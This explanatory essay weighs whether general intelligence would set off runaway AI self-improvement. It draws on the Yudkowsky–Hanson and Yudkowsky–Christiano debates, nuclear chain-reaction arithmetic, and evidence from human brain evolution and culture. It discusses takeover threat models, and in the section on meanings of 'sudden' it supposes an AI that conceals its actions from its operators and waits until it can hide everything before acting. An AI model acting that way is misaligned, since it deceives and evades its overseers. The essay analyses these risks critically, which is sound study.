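# Would general intelligence set off a cascade of capability gains in AI, and which stage would come first?

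## The question and the three stages it concerns

Researchers disagree about whether artificial intelligence (AI) will keep improving at a fairly steady rate or reach a point after which its abilities increase sharply. One argument for such a point comes from human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains contain the same main structures, and ours has no extra module for engineering. The human brain is three or four times larger, has a more developed prefrontal cortex and differs somewhat in its wiring. Those differences built up gradually, yet humans have traveled to the moon, while chimpanzees have developed no technology close to what that required.

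Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw this comparison in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Both are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about advanced AI. They infer that if small changes could do this to an ape, something similar can probably happen to an AI. They call this pattern a threshold effect, in which a small change in a smoothly varying quantity produces a large change in results. Their standard example is a nuclear pile, where a little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies down into one that runs away.

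Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. Language transformed the lives of early humans, and science and industry did so again much later, but AI systems learn from human writing and so had some command of all three from the outset. AI may therefore already have undergone whatever change made the difference for apes. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI could lack some other ingredient, perhaps long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and that its capabilities could jump once a laboratory adds it. This is possible but hard to test, because we don't know which change mattered in our ancestors and so can't measure how far a given AI is from an equivalent one.

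### Where the idea comes from

Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces the idea to Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on early computer designs, gave the prediction its best-known form in a 1965 paper, whose central paragraph is reprinted in Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

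Good added the condition, often dropped when he is quoted, that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge included the condition when he quoted Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), but thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence. In Vinge's view, such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. Good also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before 2000. He was wrong about the date, but that does not affect his argument.

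Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". A machine could design a better machine without starting an explosion, because the process peters out if each improvement is smaller than the one before. Good assumes what the philosopher David Chalmers later named the "proportionality thesis": among systems of a certain class, a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. Good also starts from a machine already far above every human, so his argument doesn't cover what happens at or below the human level.

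In 2008 Yudkowsky debated this question with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, in a series of blog posts that MIRI later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson took Yudkowsky's view to be that a single AI might grow in about a week from insignificance to being strong enough to take over the world, which Hanson put at more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth. Yudkowsky replied that he instead imagined it taking some number of years to bring the AI to a critical point, after which it would grow by a factor of between a hundred and a million before it had advanced nanotechnology, and then grow further. He added that a rise lasting two years would support his argument as well as one lasting a week.

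Hanson questioned how strong the loop would be. He argued that dozens of factors in a growing economy speed one another up, yet the result is still usually ordinary exponential growth. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better ones. The team produced a working hypertext system and a famous public demonstration, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools depend on thousands of small insights, which only a large community can generate. Yudkowsky objected that a mouse leaves its user's brain unchanged, while an AI could rewrite the thing that does the inventing. That is a real difference, but it does not show that the rewriting would be easy, and Hanson kept pressing him on this.

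By 2025, Yudkowsky's case for expecting disaster no longer depended on a sudden takeoff, meaning a rapid passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond humans. In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, he and Soares call such a takeoff "decently likely" but write that their case requires only that AI keeps getting better until it surpasses us. Thresholds matter to them because crossing one would leave little time to react.

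### General intelligence, rapid gains and world-ending capability

In a familiar story, an AI reaches human level, redesigns itself within days and kills everyone. The story combines three events that need separate names.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of fields, including unfamiliar ones. Rapid gains occur when AI capability rises much faster than its earlier trend, whatever the cause. World-ending capability is the ability to kill or permanently disempower humanity, given the circumstances at the time, whether or not the AI ever uses it.

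Each of these could in principle happen without the other two. Yudkowsky describes an "intelligence fizzle", which he does not expect, in which general intelligence arrives on its own. Engineers build an AI as able as John von Neumann, a mathematician whom many colleagues considered the quickest mind they had met. It achieves less than he did because the easy discoveries have already been made. Millions of copies accomplish only slightly more than one, humans remain cheaper to employ, and life changes little.

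Simple arithmetic illustrates the fizzle. Suppose an AI that puts an amount of work *w* into improving itself gets back only the logarithm of *w*. It then adds that return to its effort and tries again, which gives log(*w* + log *w*), and so on. With *w* at one million and natural logarithms, the first round yields about 13.8 units. Feeding those back in raises the yield by only about a hundred-thousandth of a unit, so the loop exists but adds almost nothing. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher Toby Ord allows for a less bleak version, in which AI might take over the full range of human research skills and progress might still flatten off because of rising complexity or fundamental limits.

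Rapid gains without general intelligence are just as easy to picture. A new training method might triple the pace of progress in mathematics and programming, where a computer can mark the answers, but do nothing for skills that are hard to mark automatically. The systems would improve faster than their past trend but remain specialists. Something similar happened on a small scale in 2016, when AlphaGo, a program that could only play the board game Go, shocked the public by beating the champion Lee Sedol.

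Suppose someone connects a program that is excellent at designing viruses, but useless at everything else, to an automated laboratory that makes whatever the program designs. If one of those viruses could wipe out humanity, the program and laboratory together have world-ending capability, even if the program has not improved for years. How much ability an AI needs to be this dangerous therefore depends on what people have already built and what they let it control.

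A general learner can in principle take up both AI research and virology, so general intelligence would make both of the other events more likely. But this doesn't settle which event would come first, and some writers treat the order as the question to debate. In the post *ordering capability thresholds*, Tamsin Leake writes the order of such events as inequalities, so that each possible future corresponds to a different sequence.

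### How present AI models gain ability

Developers train a modern model rather than writing its abilities by hand. They build a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. A language model repeats this process an enormous number of times as it learns to predict the next fragment of text.

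The model then goes through further training, known as post-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent progress in coding and mathematics to this technique. Reinforcement learning works well in these fields because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when choosing a new research direction.

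Developers can use computing power to train a larger network on more data, to extend post-training, or to let the finished model work through more intermediate steps before it answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from computing power at the time of use, and less from size alone. Developers with more computing power can also run more AI agents (systems that act in the world with limited human oversight) at once. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* gives the survey's estimate that the biggest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in 2025.

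Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters (essentially its weights), while an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is a factor of about 1,200. A human brain is three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so the growth from GPT-2 to GPT-4 equals between five and six such enlargements in succession. The models became far more useful, but none of those enlargements produced a gap like the one between chimpanzees and people. Because parameters are a poor match for brain volume, this is only weak evidence against the simplest version of the analogy, in which making the same kind of system three or four times larger is enough to produce such a gap.

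By December 2026 leading models can complete tasks that take a human expert about a working week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, takes that figure from tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, and reports that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind. For example, Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

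### The slide, the edge and the fall

Rapid gains could come from two sources. There may be a stretch in which spending ten times as much on computing power or training improves AI far more than it usually does. Or AI systems may start to do the research that improves AI, with each generation building a more capable successor, which is called recursive self-improvement. The two could look identical on a graph of capability, but they would stop for different reasons. The first ends when developers stop paying for more computing power, while the second might continue on the computers already in place.

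Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI safety, discussed this distinction with Yudkowsky in a written exchange in September 2021. Tallinn had described Yudkowsky's view as a "pit of generality", in which an AI that gets close enough to the rim is bound to improve catastrophically. He said this improvement could begin through recursive feedback or simply from turning up the settings of a training run. Yudkowsky replied that these were separate propositions. One was that a sufficiently capable AI can climb to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The other was that, before any such point, there may be ranges in which performance rises steeply just because developers add training time or hardware. The two could happen at the same time but would still be distinct events.

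They settled on three terms. A "slide" is a path on which AI scales up into strange new abilities through more training and computing power. The "edge" is the point at which the AI's own capacity for improvement takes over, and the "fall" is what comes after. Yudkowsky was sure that a long enough slide goes over the edge, but he had no firm view about how fast a slide would be, or whether an AI would reach the edge partway through one. He also conceded that AI in the 2010s had scaled and generalised much faster and earlier than the picture he had defended against Hanson, which means he had underrated the slide.

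He was most confident that an AI well above von Neumann's level would "go Foom", the debaters' term for an explosive rise. He thought von Neumann himself could very likely do it if he could think at high speed, read his own source code and test altered copies of himself. The main thing that might hold him back was the fear of damaging his own goals. Tallinn picked up on this because it means that an AI close to such a rise would face its own version of the problem of controlling a smarter successor.

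Yudkowsky was less sure about intelligence below von Neumann's level. He thought somewhat less intelligent people might manage it too, and so might an AI less intelligent than a human, if its parts were easier to separate and test than a brain's. He insisted that his uncertainty was no reason to think AI must rise far above humans first. Tallinn thought the human case limited how sharp the threshold could be, because the human genome seems to have ended up right at it. Presumably he meant that evolution had no reason to stop at exactly that point, so the threshold is more likely to be broad than sharp.

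So the cascade need not begin when AI reaches general intelligence. General intelligence could arrive well before the cascade starts or, if Yudkowsky's guess about easily tested parts is right, somewhat after. His confidence about what happens above von Neumann's level also depends on how much further improvement each round of improvement yields. One has to know this to rule out the fizzle, in which machines match von Neumann but no cascade follows.

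## How small improvements can produce sudden results

In a threshold effect, the same small change in the underlying quantity affects the result far more inside a narrow range than outside it. This can happen even if nothing new enters the process in that range.

The definition of a threshold involves an input and a result, so a claim that AI has a threshold is incomplete without both. The input might be computing power and the result a test score, or the input might be ability and the result its effect on the world.

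### Cascades, cycles and insights

In November 2008, during the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky published the essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, which describes three ways that steady effort can produce very uneven progress.

In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one. Yudkowsky's main example is the human lineage. He guessed that modeling the minds of others led to better self-modeling, which supported recursion (thoughts nested inside thoughts), which made language possible. Language led to politics, which rewarded those who could outwit their rivals, and eventually mates came to prefer the witty. He added "or something" because fossils provide little evidence of the order. On this account, natural selection worked at its usual rate but produced a series of improvements, each easy to reach from the last. This series never started in chimpanzees.

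Yudkowsky's other example is farming. Settled farmers traded repeatedly with the same people, which led to records of debts and then to writing. Farm surpluses also fed cities, where some people could spend their whole lives on one subject. In replies printed in the book version of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Hanson accepted that writing was part of the cascade. But he was mainly interested in the roughly hundredfold rise in growth rates that came with farming, and he found it implausible that writing was the main cause. He thought specialization was a more likely cause, though still a doubtful one. So even when we know roughly the order of events, it is hard to say which step mattered most. Yudkowsky conceded that predicting what will cascade is even harder.

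A cycle is a feedback loop in which a process's output becomes its input and the same kind of step repeats. An insight is a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, as Newton's calculus did. To illustrate the lack of an insight, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve the ability to add five to a number, and later a separate ability to add six to odd numbers. They never evolve general addition, because the special cases they have accumulated already cover almost everything they meet. Hanson replied that insights vary enormously in scope, probably with many narrow ones and a few broad ones. If so, a large jump from a single insight would require one of the rare broad ones.

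One insight can lead to another, but insights don't form a cycle, because repeating one brings no further gain. Nobody can repeat what Newton did and get a calculus twice as powerful. Yudkowsky's example of a cycle was the first nuclear reactor, the only one of his examples in which anyone could calculate the threshold.

### The arithmetic of the pile

In late 1942 physicists led by Enrico Fermi stacked graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splits that each split causes.

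One starting fission causes *k* more, those cause *k*² more, and so on. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − *k*) when *k* is below 1.

| *k* | Total fissions from one starting fission |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.9994 | about 1,667 |
| 1 or more | no limit |

Raising *k* from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a fission to the chain's average total, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 removes the limit on that total. nuceng.ca (2004), a training text on reactors, compares the core to an amplifier whose gain grows as it nears the critical point.

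A real pile never starts from a single fission, because uranium keeps releasing a few neutrons on its own. *Subcritical Multiplication Factor* (US Department of Energy (DOE), 1993) gives an example in which 100 neutrons enter in every generation and *k* is 0.6. The total climbs from 100 to 160, then 196 and 218, and settles near 250. Below the threshold, a constant supply of neutrons raises the total to a higher but stable level.

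Fermi's team watched this happen on December 2, 1942. They drew the last control rod out in stages, and each time the neutron count rose and leveled off, as Fermi had predicted. In mid-afternoon he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the count would keep climbing, which it did. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) gives the pile's *k* with all absorbers removed as about 1.0006. That is only about an eighth of one percent above 0.9994, at which the reaction would have leveled off. In *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, another supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that the radioactivity doubled every two minutes, rising about 16,000-fold in 28 minutes.

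There were plenty of signs that the pile was nearing criticality. Fermi measured the activity of a metal foil near the center at 42 counts per minute when the pile had 15 layers, 1,360 at layer 45, 4,400 at layer 51 and 12,400 at layer 54. The activity had risen almost 300-fold, and the reaction still could not sustain itself. If AI research works similarly, AI should multiply the output of human researchers many times over before it can keep the research going without them. The time this leaves people to react depends on how quickly *k* is rising.

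Crossing the threshold also did not make the pile explode, because a small share of neutrons emerges only after a delay, and just above *k* = 1 the reaction cannot grow without them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, reports that the intensity took about four hours to double when a control rod was one centimeter past the critical position. The reaction becomes dangerous when *k* is about 0.65 percent above 1, where it no longer needs the delayed neutrons. The doubling time then falls to a small fraction of a second, as the Los Alamos report *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* explains. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*. In AI research, long training runs and slow experiments might slow progress in the same way that delayed neutrons slow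 the reaction.

### Where the comparison with discovery fails

Yudkowsky acknowledged in the essay that researchers can't repeat an identical step as neutrons do. A programmer cannot apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so each improvement has to be new. He did not expect a self-improving AI to follow the smooth, calculable curve of a uranium pile, but he thought one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement sets off on average.

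The average, *k*, is of limited use if it keeps changing. In Fermi's pile, *k* depended on the uranium, the graphite and the rods, and at such low power the number of neutrons in flight made almost no difference to it. In AI research, however, the systems' growing ability helps determine *k*. More capable systems might raise *k* by finding improvements more easily, but it might also fall as the easy improvements run out.

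Suppose the first improvement leads to 1.1 times as much improvement in the next round, and that this factor, *k*, then shrinks by 5 percent every round. The improvement per round grows for two rounds, then dwindles. The total is about nine and a half times the original improvement, slightly less than if *k* had stayed at 0.9 throughout. A *k* that starts above 1 therefore doesn't guarantee a runaway. Economists who study growth have equations for how the difficulty of research changes as knowledge accumulates. Yudkowsky had suggested in the essay that they mostly left the source of discoveries unexplained, but he withdrew the remark after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to this work.

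It is also easy to overestimate *k*, because only gains that help to produce further gains count toward it. In *Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive* (2008), Yudkowsky used this to explain why Engelbart's tools never set off runaway improvement. If Engelbart expected cutting and pasting to make people 20 percent better at intellectual work, but overestimated tenfold how much of that work consists of struggling with the typewriter, the real gain is 2 percent. And if a firm makes 1 percent of the technical progress it uses and buys the rest, becoming 50 percent better at making progress raises its overall rate by only half a percent. A tool can therefore be very useful and still leave the loop far below the threshold.

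Readers of the 2008 essay raised a more basic objection. A commenter named Tyrrell pointed out that Fermi had used a quantitative model to predict that the pile would become critical between layers 56 and 57. Yudkowsky had nothing comparable for AI. Tyrrell thought Hanson was more like Fermi, since Hanson was forecasting from a body of theory while Yudkowsky warned in general terms that such forecasts can go wrong. Another reader thought this gave Hanson too much credit, because his theory amounted to a rough line through a few historical events, but agreed that Yudkowsky had no quantitative model. The pile example made a takeoff plausible, but Hanson had already accepted that it was somewhat plausible.

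We can't infer from the story how likely an AI threshold is, so the objection is right on that point. The story also makes Fermi's foresight sound more theoretical than it was. Smyth reports that the team's earlier experiments had led them to underestimate the multiplication factors, and that the pile became critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. The team located the threshold by measuring as they built. They left a foil in the pile every night, and Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by the foil's activity. The result fell from 390 at layer 15 to 149 at layer 36 and 9.5 at layer 54, so it was easy to extend the curve to zero, which put the threshold at about layer 56.

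Nobody has found a quantity for AI that is known to reach zero at a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood fission, and they see this as a reason to stop. They are right that not knowing where a threshold lies doesn't make it distant, but it also doesn't make it close or show that one exists.

### Three meanings of "sudden"

People who call an advance in AI sudden may mean that the underlying ability jumped, that the score used to measure it jumped, or that the consequences changed abruptly even though ability rose smoothly.

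AlphaGo is a disputed case of a jump in ability. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky said that AlphaGo added only a little to existing AI technology and yet broke the trend in Go performance. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI and expects a much more gradual takeoff, thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the break. Individual programmers had written the strongest earlier programs, and then a large laboratory started work on Go with far more to spend. Christiano proposed plotting playing strength against research spending. He guessed that the trend would roughly hold, though he admitted he did not know the history in much detail. If he is right, the jump came from higher spending rather than a higher return on it. This seems a fair test for other cases too, because a rise that merely follows a surge in spending is little evidence about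 thresholds in intelligence itself.

Two graphs in the essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* show how the choice of scale can make the same recent progress in AI look gradual or sudden. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, progress follows a shallow straight line. On METR's time horizon, which measures the length of task that models can complete, it curves steeply upward. According to the essay, the time horizon is roughly ten raised to a multiple of a model's total score on METR's tasks, so equal gains in score multiply the horizon by equal factors. If ability were proportional to the horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, two successive Anthropic models, would be a bigger advance than everything in AI before it. That is hard to believe, which suggests that much of the steepness comes from the scale. But there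 is no better reason to treat the straight line as the true one, because no theory gives intelligence a natural scale as thermodynamics did for temperature.

The pile is the clearest case of a jump in consequences. Yudkowsky reminded Christiano that there had been an almost critical pile "one hour earlier" than the critical one. He also gave a hypothetical example of an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing and has reason to wait, since its operators would notice the rest. Once it can hide everything, it can act, so a small gain in ability would completely change its behavior. The example assumes that the AI wants to do something its operators would stop, which is a separate question, but it shows how steady progress on every test could precede an abrupt event.

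Disagreements about takeoff often persist because each side has a different measure of progress in mind. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Yudkowsky expects growth to stay near 5 percent a year until AI kills everyone, because regulation would keep moderately useful systems out of most of the economy, so a smooth graph of world output would not be evidence against his view. When Christiano asked whether they could agree that the rate of AI progress is measurable, Yudkowsky asked what the vertical axis would be. Christiano suggested the falling amount of computing power needed for a given task, or the quality of results from a fixed budget. Yudkowsky said the first would be "cool" to measure but was not obviously relevant to anything important.

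Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about how ability leads to consequences. Christiano argued that if a system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and would have done so years before. Yudkowsky objected to this kind of reasoning because a loop with a *k* of 0.999 behaves nothing like one with a *k* of 1.001. He is right that the loops differ in more than speed, since the weaker one multiplies its input a thousandfold and then levels off, while the stronger one keeps growing.

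But the pile also partly supports Christiano's view. Just above the threshold, its reaction ran away slowly, taking hours to double, so a slow runaway can come before a fast one. Fermi could keep it in that narrow range because he controlled the rod. If a self-improving AI raised its own *k*, the slow phase might end before anyone could use it.

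## What changed when humans emerged

Yudkowsky had to guess at the order of the steps in the human cascade. Researchers have dated many of these steps from fossils, stone tools and genomes, and the dates help test explanations of the cascade. For example, if a larger brain was enough to make humans powerful, they should have become powerful soon after their brains grew.

### From the split with chimpanzees to industry

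*Complete sequencing of ape genomes* puts the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages at 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago. Stone tools came two or three million years later. Nobody expects to find the first stone tool, so *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates its age by extrapolating back from the dates of known sites. The estimate is 3.15 to 3.44 million years ago for the Oldowan, the earliest widespread style of stone tool. Including the tools from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya, moves the estimate for the start of toolmaking back to about 3.9 million years ago.

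Whoever made those tools probably had a brain not much larger than a chimpanzee's. In a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel uses skull capacity to estimate the number of neurons in extinct species. She estimates that *Australopithecus*, which lived before and alongside the first members of our genus, *Homo*, had no more than 35 billion, compared with 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. Her estimates are 50 to 60 billion for early species of *Homo*, about 62 billion for *Homo erectus*, and 76 to 90 billion for *Homo heidelbergensis* and the Neanderthals, which is within the range of people today.

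*The revolution that wasn't* (McBrearty and Brooks, 2000) links the origin of *Homo sapiens* to the start of the African Middle Stone Age, 250,000 to 300,000 years ago, if some fossils whose species name is disputed count as *Homo sapiens*. The table's dates for farming, cities and writing are rough and come from a commenter in the online discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*.

| Years ago | Event |
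|---|---|
| 5.5–6.3 million | Human and chimpanzee lineages separate |
| 3.1–3.9 million | Deliberate flaking of stone begins |
| 1–2 million | *Homo erectus*, with about 62 billion neurons |
| 125,000–750,000 | First tools that are very hard to reinvent alone |
| 250,000–300,000 | *Homo sapiens* and the African Middle Stone Age |
| 40,000–76,000 | Beads in South Africa and Kenya |
| 12,000 | Farming |
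| 9,000 | Earliest known city |
| 5,000 | Writing |
| 250 | Industrial revolution |

### A larger brain of the usual primate kind

An adult human brain weighs about 1.5 kilograms and a chimpanzee's about 400 grams. Biologists long paid more attention to brain size relative to the body. The human brain is about seven times as large as expected for a mammal of our weight. But capuchin monkeys score higher than gorillas on this measure, even though gorillas do better on cognitive tests. Herculano-Houzel argues that researchers should count neurons instead.

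*The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) reports that brain weight increases with the number of neurons at different rates in different groups of mammals. Herculano-Houzel's laboratory counts brain cells by breaking tissue down into a suspension of loose cell nuclei and counting the nuclei. Ten times as many neurons make a rodent brain about 35 times heavier but a primate brain only about 11 times heavier, because the average size of primate neurons changes little as their number rises. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, which is close to the 93 billion or so that the primate rule predicts for a brain of 1.5 kilograms and far more than the 12 billion that the rodent rule predicts.

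In this sense, the human brain is a scaled-up primate brain. The fit may be less close than those figures imply. Goriely (2024) argues in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the true number of neurons in the human brain could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion, and the low end would be a third below the prediction.

The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, which handles much of perception and planning. In *Cortical cell and neuron density estimates in one chimpanzee hemisphere*, Collins, Turner and colleagues (2016) counted neurons in samples from 742 places across one half of a chimpanzee's cortex and estimated that this half held 3.7 billion neurons. Doubling that gives about 7.4 billion for the whole cortex.

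| | Chimpanzee | Human | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain weight | 400 g | 1,500 g | 3.8 |
| Neurons in the whole brain | 28 billion (predicted) | 86 billion | 3.1 |
| Neurons in the cortex | 7.4 billion | 16 billion | 2.2 |

The ratio of cortical neurons is uncertain too. According to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, three studies of the human cortex found averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons, so humans may have 1.4 to 2.8 times as many as chimpanzees. Even the highest ratio is smaller than the ratio of brain weights.

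The cortex is also where the scaling rule works least well. It predicts 25 billion cortical neurons for a primate brain of our size, about nine billion more than Herculano-Houzel's figure for humans, though the review *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes the human count as normal for such a brain. Either way, our cortex does not have unusually many neurons for its size. The prefrontal cortex, which Yudkowsky and Soares call more developed in humans, does not seem to have grown out of proportion either. *No relative expansion of the number of prefrontal neurons* reports that it follows the same growth rule as in other primates and stands out mainly for its absolute number of neurons.

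Absolute numbers of neurons don't settle the matter either. In her 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans had more neurons than any other animal. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, then counted 257 billion in an African elephant, three times the human total. But 97.5 percent of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and only about six billion were in the rest of the brain. The number of neurons can therefore explain human ability only if those in the cortex matter most.

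Herculano-Houzel noticed that humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas about three times as many as baboons, yet only the increase from gorillas to humans led to anything like human technology. She suggested that ability may rise much faster than the number of neurons, because neurons work in combination, and that there might be a threshold at "critical points of information processing". Nobody has shown where such a point would lie. *Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* describes the evidence as ambiguous even in primates, whose cognition has been studied the most.

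The biological changes behind the larger brain could have been slight, since small adjustments to the timing of growth might be enough to produce many more neurons. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites experiments on lab-grown brain tissue in which one phase of cell division lasted 17.5 hours in human precursor cells and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee cells.

Hominin brain size also appears to have increased gradually. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Puschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) examined 285 skulls covering about seven million years. Because many dates and relationships are uncertain, the analysis was repeated on 1,000 versions of the data and the family tree. Within a species, later individuals tended to have larger brains for their body size, and this trend was steeper in recent species, including our own,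 than in early ones such as *Australopithecus africanus*. Brain growth therefore accelerated, but there is no sign of a single leap. However, the sample averages only one skull per 25,000 years, so a burst lasting a few thousand years could easily look gradual.

### What toddlers do better than apes

Humans might have evolved larger brains that made them better at everything, or they might have evolved particular skills for learning from one another and built their other abilities on those. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested these two explanations in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by comparing young children with apes. If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should beat apes by a similar margin on every kind of task. If the difference lies in social learning, children still years away from school should match apes at handling objects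 and beat them at dealing with people.

The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and care centers. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tasks over several days. The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes. In one, participants had to follow a reward as its hiding place moved. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone else sees or intends.

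| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Reading others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that the results strongly support the cultural explanation and give no support to a general advantage. Chimpanzees were indeed far better than the children at using the stick. But much of the social gap comes from learning by demonstration, which the researchers tested in just three trials. Without that scale, the children's average lead on the social tests falls from 38 percentage points to 20.

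The children also did better than both kinds of ape on all three causal tasks that did not require a tool. For example, they were better at inferring from a rattle which container held the reward. Herrmann and colleagues accept that humans might therefore specialize in understanding hidden causes, such as other people's thoughts. That would be a more general ability than the social skills they had proposed.

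Two features of the design further limit the conclusion. The study compared toddlers with much more mature chimpanzees, ten years old on average, so equal scores don't show equal capacity. The children had also been using language for about a year, so the test cannot separate an inborn social skill from the benefits of talking. One comparison in the paper suggests that social skill is not enough by itself for animals to build on each other's inventions. Dogs, which have not done this, do better than chimpanzees on social tasks and worse on physical ones.

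### Culture that builds on itself

Many animals learn from one another, and some chimpanzee groups have their own ways of using tools. *The transition from animal to human culture* points out that such traditions can last for generations but generally do not improve. Human culture is cumulative, meaning people add to what they inherit until they have techniques nobody could have invented alone. Researchers call this the ratchet effect, because each generation keeps most of the previous one's gains. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no evidence of ratcheting in chimpanzees beyond tools with three parts.

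Language would help each generation build on the techniques of the last, since it lets people explain a technique as well as show it. Some scholars give language a much larger role. Boeckx (2023) cites Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky as the leading example of scholars who attribute a recent cognitive revolution to one or a few key changes in the genome and brain. He thinks such accounts have lost their appeal. Speech leaves no fossils, so it is very hard to tell when it began.

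Experiments indirectly support the role of language. In studies reviewed in *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, volunteers passed paper airplanes, hand-axes or baskets down a chain, each person trying to improve on the previous design. Designs were more likely to improve when people could teach or talk, and when groups were larger or partly connected. Participants did not have to understand why a design worked, provided they copied the successful ones. But all of them had grown up with language and culture, so the experiments show what helps improvements accumulate rather than what first made accumulation possible.

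The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that accumulated culture then changed human biology. According to a commenter's summary in *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, once people knew how to process food, they could manage with smaller stomachs and support larger brains. Larger brains let them learn more culture, which made large brains even more valuable. This is a feedback loop in the sense used in the previous section, and it involves both genes and habits.

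Herculano-Houzel's figures show why food might have limited brain size. A billion neurons use about six kilocalories a day, so a human brain uses about 516, a quarter of the body's total. The 60 billion neurons that our ancestors added since their brains were the size of an orangutan's use 360 of those kilocalories, which a great ape would struggle to find on its usual diet. She favors the primatologist Richard Wrangham's proposal that cooking solved the problem by making food quicker to eat and richer in usable energy. If he is right, a cultural skill came before much of the brain's growth, because people have to learn to control fire.

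Henrich also notes that European explorers died in places where local hunter-gatherers lived comfortably, and that some isolated groups forgot how to make complex technology such as boats after their numbers fell. In some tests of working memory, chimpanzees outperform people. These cases show that people with modern brains achieve surprisingly little without the right culture, though they don't show that apes would achieve much if they had it.

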